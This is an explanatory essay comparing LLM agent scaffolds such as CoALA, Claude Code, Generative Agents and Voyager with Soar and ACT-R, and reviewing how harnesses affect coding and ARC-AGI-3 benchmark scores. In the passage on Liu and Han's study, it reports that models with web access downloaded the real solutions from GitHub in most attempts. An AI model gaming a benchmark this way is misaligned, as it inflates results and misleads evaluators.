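Astra's benchmark scores depend partly on the software around the model. An LLM alone can only continue a text. To repair a program or play a game, it needs an agent scaffold, also known as a harness, which runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions it outputs and controls what goes into its context window. By 2026, common scaffolds had long-term notes, stores of skills and a cycle of action and observation, all of which have counterparts in Soar. Some designers drew on the older work, while others seem to have found similar solutions after meeting the same problems.

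### An LLM as a set of production rules

Four researchers at Princeton University made the comparison explicit. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed CoALA, a framework for describing and designing agents built on LLMs. Their argument starts with the origin of production rules. In the 1940s the logician Emil Post studied rules for rewriting strings of symbols, such as

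*XYZ* → *XWZ*

This rule allows *XWZ* to replace *XYZ*. A set of such rules determines which strings are possible, but a working program also needs control flow to decide which rule to apply next. Allen Newell later replaced the strings with facts about a situation. For example, a thermostat in a 1972 book by Newell and Herbert Simon has a rule that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Cognitive architectures then added memories, senses and a procedure for choosing among actions.

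An LLM also works on strings. If *X* is the prompt and *Y*ᵢ is one possible continuation, the model can be seen as holding a huge number of productions of the form

*X* → *X Y*ᵢ

with a probability *P*(*Y*ᵢ | *X*) for each. Running the model picks one of them. Prompting techniques then supply some control flow. In self-critique, for example, the model turns a question into a question with an answer, adds a criticism of the answer, and finally adds a better answer. Sumers and colleagues reasoned that if LLMs resemble production systems, the control structures that researchers designed for production systems might also help to turn LLMs into agents.

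The analogy does not hold for individual rules. A production rule does nothing if its condition does not match, but an LLM always produces a continuation, so it never reaches an impasse. An LLM also has no separate rules that a programmer could read or delete. Sumers and colleagues name this opacity, along with the randomness of the output, as the main disadvantage of LLMs compared with traditional production systems.

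Soar and LLMs also make decisions differently. All of Soar's matching rules fire together, and each can add a separate reason for or against an action, whereas an LLM's probabilities already combine whatever reasons the network has learned. The analogy is therefore more useful for deciding what to build around an LLM than for describing what happens inside one.

### Memory, actions and the decision loop

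An LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to store information between calls. In CoALA, working memory is a store in the scaffold that holds the agent's goals, recent observations and intermediate conclusions. On each call, the scaffold builds a prompt from part of this store and saves the useful parts of the reply. CoALA's episodic and semantic memories correspond to Soar's, but its procedural memory includes both the skills implicit in the LLM's weights and the agent's explicit code.

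External actions affect the world, for example by moving a robot or opening a web page, while internal actions affect only the agent's memory. The internal actions are retrieval, which copies something from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the LLM to add a new conclusion to working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. In each cycle, the agent retrieves and reasons to propose actions, evaluates them and selects one. It then carries it out, observes the result and begins again.

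Sumers and colleagues illustrate the framework with an assistant for an online shop. Its semantic memory holds the list of goods, and its episodic memory holds each customer's purchases and conversations. The assistant should be able to add to its episodic memory but only read its semantic memory, because it should not change the list of goods. If a customer asks for walking boots, the assistant could retrieve the customer's last order, reason that the customer prefers cheap shoes, compare three pairs and recommend one. It would then store the conversation for next time.

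The framework also made it easier to compare existing agents. SayCan, a kitchen robot from 2022, chose among 551 fixed skills and had no internal actions. ReAct, from the same year, reasoned once before each external action. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, compared several lines of reasoning before submitting an answer, but had no long-term memory. Most agents at the time proposed a single action and carried it out, without the comparison of options that takes up much of Soar's decision cycle.

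CoALA's categories are loose, however. A Wikipedia database, for example, could be part of an agent's semantic memory or its environment. Sumers and colleagues suggest that it counts as memory if only the agent can change it, and as environment if others can too. The framework can also describe a kitchen robot and a crossword solver equally well, so the fact that an agent fits it is not evidence that the agent is well designed.

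### One coding task, step by step

Claude Code is a widely used scaffold for programming, which Anthropic distinguishes from Claude, the model inside it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses a request to "fix the failing tests" as its example of a task. Suppose the tests are for an online shop, and one fails because the program applies a discount twice.

| Step | What happens | Older counterpart |
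|---|---|---|
| Start the session | The scaffold loads project instructions, saved notes and short descriptions of the available skills into the context window | Retrieval from long-term memory into working memory |
| Run the tests | Claude requests a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the context window | The output and input phases of a cognitive cycle |
| Read the error | Claude reasons that the discount may apply twice | Drawing conclusions in working memory |
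| Find the code | A subagent searches hundreds of files and returns a summary | A module that passes its result through a buffer |
| Edit the file | Claude loads a skill file on changing prices, then corrects the code | Use of procedural memory |
| Run the tests again | All the tests pass | Comparing the current state with the goal |
| Finish | Claude saves a note on where the shop calculates discounts | Adding a fact to long-term memory |

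Of the parts of a language-model agent, the context window most closely matches a component of older cognitive architectures. As in Soar and ACT-R, information must enter this limited store before the agent can use it. But each ACT-R buffer holds only one chunk, while the context window can hold whole files, the conversation so far and the output of many commands.

When its context window is nearly full, Claude Code compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code, but may lose detailed instructions from early on. ACT-R's memories fade according to a fixed equation, whereas what survives compaction depends on how well the summary was written.

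Claude Code's long-term memory consists mainly of text files. Developers write lasting instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, such as a rule that all prices must use the shop's own rounding function. Claude records what it has learned in another file, MEMORY.md, and each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first. Claude Code also saves every message and tool result on disk, much as Soar's episodic memory records every decision. A developer can resume an old session from this record, but a new session starts without it.

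A skill file contains instructions for a particular kind of work. Claude sees only the file's description until it needs the rest, so the description serves a similar purpose to the condition of a production rule. But Claude judges whether the description fits the task, whereas Soar checks for an exact match. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of a skill for checking user interface changes, which lets Claude carry out steps that the developer used to do by hand.

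The loop has three phases, which Anthropic describes as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The phases can blend together, and Claude decides what each step needs. If a developer types a correction while a command is running, Claude reads it as soon as the command finishes, much as Soar takes in new information at the start of a cycle. But one pass through Claude's loop can include pages of reasoning and a command that runs for minutes, whereas Soar is designed to finish a cycle within 50 milliseconds and builds long reasoning out of many cycles.

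Subagents are the loosest match. Each normally starts without the main conversation and works in its own context window, so its searches don't fill up the main agent's window. ACT-R's modules similarly do a lot of work internally and pass on a small result. However, ACT-R has a fixed set of modules for different jobs, such as vision and movement, while a scaffold can start a subagent for whatever job comes up. A subagent also reports only to the agent that started it, so the setup lacks the competition and general broadcast of a global workspace.

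### Recency, importance and relevance

The simulated town of Smallville, which came up earlier as a possible home for a global workspace, has an influential memory system. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled the town with 25 characters controlled by ChatGPT. Each character's experiences go into a list of plain-English sentences, from "the refrigerator is empty" to a conversation about a Valentine's Day party. The list soon becomes too long for the context window, so the scaffold gives every memory a score:

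score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory. ChatGPT rates the importance of each new memory from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance, measured using embeddings, is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The scaffold rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them and puts the memories with the highest totals into the prompt.

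Suppose a customer asks Isabella, who runs the café, what she is doing this week. Her memory of planning the party might score 0.5 for recency, 0.8 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 2.2. The empty refrigerator, which she has just noticed, might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 1.3. The party plans would therefore be more likely to appear in ChatGPT's prompt and in its reply.

ACT-R also favours recent memories and those connected with the current context, but its equation adds up a trace from every use of a fact, so a fact used ten times is easier to retrieve than one used once. In Smallville only the latest retrieval counts, and forgetting is much slower. Smallville's recency value is still 0.79 after 48 hours, whereas in ACT-R the trace of a single use loses 86% of its strength between the first hour and the 48th.

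The rescaling then removes most of what remains of the forgetting curve. Over a two-day simulation, the newest memory scores 1, the oldest scores 0, and one halfway between scores 0.47, close to the 0.5 that a straight line would give. ACT-R's equation has to predict how long people take to retrieve a fact, but Park and colleagues needed only a reasonable ranking of memories.

Their characters also reflect when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. ChatGPT reads the latest 100 memories and proposes three general questions. The scaffold retrieves memories relevant to each question, and ChatGPT draws conclusions from them. These conclusions, called reflections, are added to the list with references to the evidence. With only observations, a student named Klaus would choose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, the neighbour he met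 most often, but when he also had reflections he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Soar's episodic memory records events automatically, but Soar has no comparable process for turning them into general facts.

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. The full system ranked highest, and results got worse as the researchers removed reflections, then plans, then observations. Its answers also ranked above those that paid online workers wrote in character, though the researchers meant the workers' answers only as a basic standard. The test shows that access to a longer and better-organised record made the characters more convincing. The researchers did not compare this scoring formula with others. Believable answers can also be false, and the characters sometimes embellished their memories.

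### A library of skills in Minecraft

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that improves at the game Minecraft without any change to its LLM's weights. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to do it. The scaffold runs the program and returns the results, for example that the agent needs two more planks. GPT-4 revises the program until a second copy of GPT-4 judges the task complete. If the task isn't complete after four rounds, the agent tries another one.

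The scaffold stores each successful program in the skill library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For a new task, it retrieves the five most relevant programs and shows them to GPT-4, which can use them as parts of a longer program. A program for fighting a zombie might first call the program for making a sword.

Soar's chunking also saves solutions for later use, but it works out which facts each solution depended on and makes those the new rule's conditions. Voyager stores the whole program without such an analysis and relies on GPT-4 to write code general enough to reuse, judge correctly whether it worked and recognise when it applies. This reliance on GPT-4 allows more mistakes, but it also lets Voyager store long procedures for situations that nobody has described in logical terms.

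Wang and colleagues tested the library by giving the agent four new tasks in a new world, with three attempts at each. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds in the successful attempts.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one attempt failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The library clearly saved time, but the agent could usually manage without it, and the rest of the design mattered at least as much. AutoGPT, the simpler agent that Goertzel had discussed, failed all twelve attempts on its own and succeeded in four when Wang's team gave it Voyager's library. In a separate test of progress from wooden to diamond tools, the library made little difference at the wooden and stone stages. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none without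 it, a difference that could easily be luck with so few runs.

### Borrowed or reinvented?

The clearest borrowing is in CoALA, whose designers used Soar as their main model and cited work by Laird's group on combining Soar with LLMs. OmegaClaw uses reasoning engines from OpenCog and NARS. More recently, *Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) names ACT-R and Soar as predecessors. In Su's agent, a scheduler chooses among modules such as a planner, a critic and a recaller at each regular "heartbeat". The scheduler learns from experience when to use each module, because Su considers fixed production rules too rigid.

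Generative Agents shows some influence from cognitive architectures, but its formula for scoring memories may have been devised independently. Park and colleagues discuss Newell, Soar and ACT-R, and note that game characters and simulated pilots built on such architectures had short- and long-term memories and a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting. They wanted the same breadth without writing every procedure by hand. But they introduce the formula as one of many possible choices and do not credit it to ACT-R. Anyone designing a memory for a busy character might think of favouring recent and relevant events without drawing on ACT-R.

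Voyager's skill library looks more like an independent reinvention. Wang and colleagues say the generality and readability of computer programs inspired it. Anthropic likewise explains Claude Code by discussing tools and limited context, without referring to theories of the mind. Other agents may descend indirectly from cognitive architectures. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes that most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring scheme from Generative Agents, whose designers knew Soar and ACT-R.

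Independent reinvention would support the older researchers more strongly. If engineers who had never read Newell also needed a small working memory, a lasting memory and a way to reuse solutions, these parts are probably a response to the demands of the job. But the resemblance is easy to exaggerate, because ordinary software had long used logs, stored procedures and loops, and even a thermostat repeatedly senses and acts.

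### The bitter lesson

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton gave a reason to doubt that such structures would last. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that can use increasing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those that imitated human understanding of the game, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

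LLMs fit this pattern when compared with Soar's handwritten rules, but the lesson's implications for scaffolds are less clear. A scaffold that tells a model to plan, then criticise, then revise contains somebody's theory of how to solve problems, and a better model may not need it. But a scaffold that lets the model run tests and try again gives it a way to search, which Sutton would favour.

Sumers and colleagues had considered that a future model might keep its entire memory in a very long context window and simulate the whole decision cycle there, and that a still later one might do all this inside its network, without writing out any steps. They thought this unlikely in the near future, but advised designers to use code sparingly and only for general methods that make up for weaknesses in LLMs, such as a search that lets the model return to an earlier choice.

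### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

Benchmarks for coding agents seem at first to support Sutton. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (2025) ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that range comes from the difference between the two models. The survey also found that more complicated scaffolds were not reliably better.

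The simplest serious competitor is mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model one tool, a command line, and does not manage the context window. *Harness Engineering* (2026) puts its score on SWE-bench Verified at about 74% or more. It also describes an experiment in which an automatic process improved a similarly bare scaffold step by step. When researchers tested the new parts separately, long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools added 3.3, and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) added 2.2. The new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3 points.

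An ablation is a test that removes one part of a system and keeps everything else the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an ablation's result holds only for the configuration tested. Memory might raise one agent's score by 5.6 points but not help another that already keeps good notes.

Other comparisons found large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Differences like this are difficult to interpret because most studies run each combination of model and scaffold only once, and repeated runs of the same agent can differ by up to six points.

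Liu and Han (2026) dealt with this problem in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by repeating runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold with many tools. No scaffold was best overall. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Changing the scaffold typically altered the result on 13% of those tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

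A few combinations did differ. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Access to information could matter more than these differences. In early runs with a web connection, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real solution from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

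*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three other models on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share is small partly because the test included only three models, all of them strong. Scaffolds made more difference to token use. One model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

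These results don't extend to every kind of work. In a preregistered analysis, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models on questions for a general assistant. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by as much as 28 points. The researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on those questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured one. The two models from other companies did not gain the same advantage from using a team of planner, actor and rater instead of the simpler ReAct. Coding may differ because tests already reveal an agent's mistakes, so a separate rater adds less.

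Structure also helps when context is scarce. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when its context window held only 20,000 tokens. In another, models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when used with a different one. Training can thus make a model depend on its scaffold, which makes it harder to tell how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

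### Two scores for one model

The largest recent effect of a scaffold was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long. The table shows the score and approximate total cost at each level of reasoning effort on ARC Prize's semi-private games.

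| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

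The best-known pair of figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, compares maximum effort with high effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gain is 35.9 points. The percentages measure how efficiently the model completes levels compared with people, not the share of games it solved.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded all private reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI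 estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Both cases show that an agent needs continuity to learn an unfamiliar game. It has to remember which hypotheses it has tested and why it is heading for a particular square. Astra's results in the standard harness were a poor guide to what it could do with its usual memory, and forgetting used more resources as well as hurting performance. This continuity is essential to the older architectures, whose working memories carry goals and partial results from one cycle to the next.

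But neither experiment shows which part of memory mattered most, because ARC Prize and OpenAI did not publish separate scores for preserved reasoning and compaction. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised ARC Prize's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Either the model reasons more at that setting than the name suggests, or much of the benefit came from handling the conversation better.

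The results also do not support building more memory modules. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness removed reasoning that Astra had learned to rely on. The adapter restored it without dividing it into episodic, semantic and procedural stores. Strands Agents, an agent software project, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The project has an interest in showing the value of harnesses, but its result suggests that the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

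The model was just as important, because preserving a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is good. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Astra scored far higher in the standard harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored well below Astra even with its memory restored.

This memory also lasts for only one game. The test did not measure whether playing one game made Astra better at the next, so it is not evidence of the kind of continual learning that Soar and NARS are designed for.

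In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves with two coloured mechanisms. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built explicit symbolic models of the world, as he had long recommended, but cautioned that nobody knew how robust this ability was. Because Astra chose the notation itself, the result is stronger evidence that symbols are useful than that people should design them by hand.

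### What did not carry over

Handwritten rules have mostly disappeared from how the agents reason. Claude has to interpret a line in CLAUDE.md, such as "use the rounding function for all prices", and may overlook it, whereas a Soar rule fires whenever its conditions match. Scaffolds still use fixed code where a mistake would be serious. Claude Code, for instance, can require permission before Claude edits a file or runs a command, and it saves a copy of each file before an edit. These rules limit what the agent may do, but they don't encode how to repair a shop's software.

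Explicit truth values have not carried over to language-model agents either. If MEMORY.md contains the sentence "the shop calculates discounts at checkout", nothing in the file shows whether this rests on one observation or fifty. NARS would attach a frequency and a confidence to the sentence and update both by a fixed formula when new evidence arrived. Claude has to notice a contradictory observation and decide whether to rewrite the note. Smallville's importance ratings measure how much an event matters, not how likely it is to be true. Its reflections do keep references to the memories that support them, which is a small part of what NARS records.

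Language-model agents differ most from earlier cognitive architectures in having no fixed architecture. Newell wanted a single set of mechanisms that would stay the same across every task, and ACT-R's researchers tied each module to evidence from psychology and the brain. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they mix a few kinds of loop and don't divide clearly into types. The agents' designers keep a planner or a memory only if it helps. According to research that Liu and Han cite, popular scaffolds have more than two new releases a day, and one scaffold's token use nearly doubled over 35 successive releases without a significant improvement in its score.
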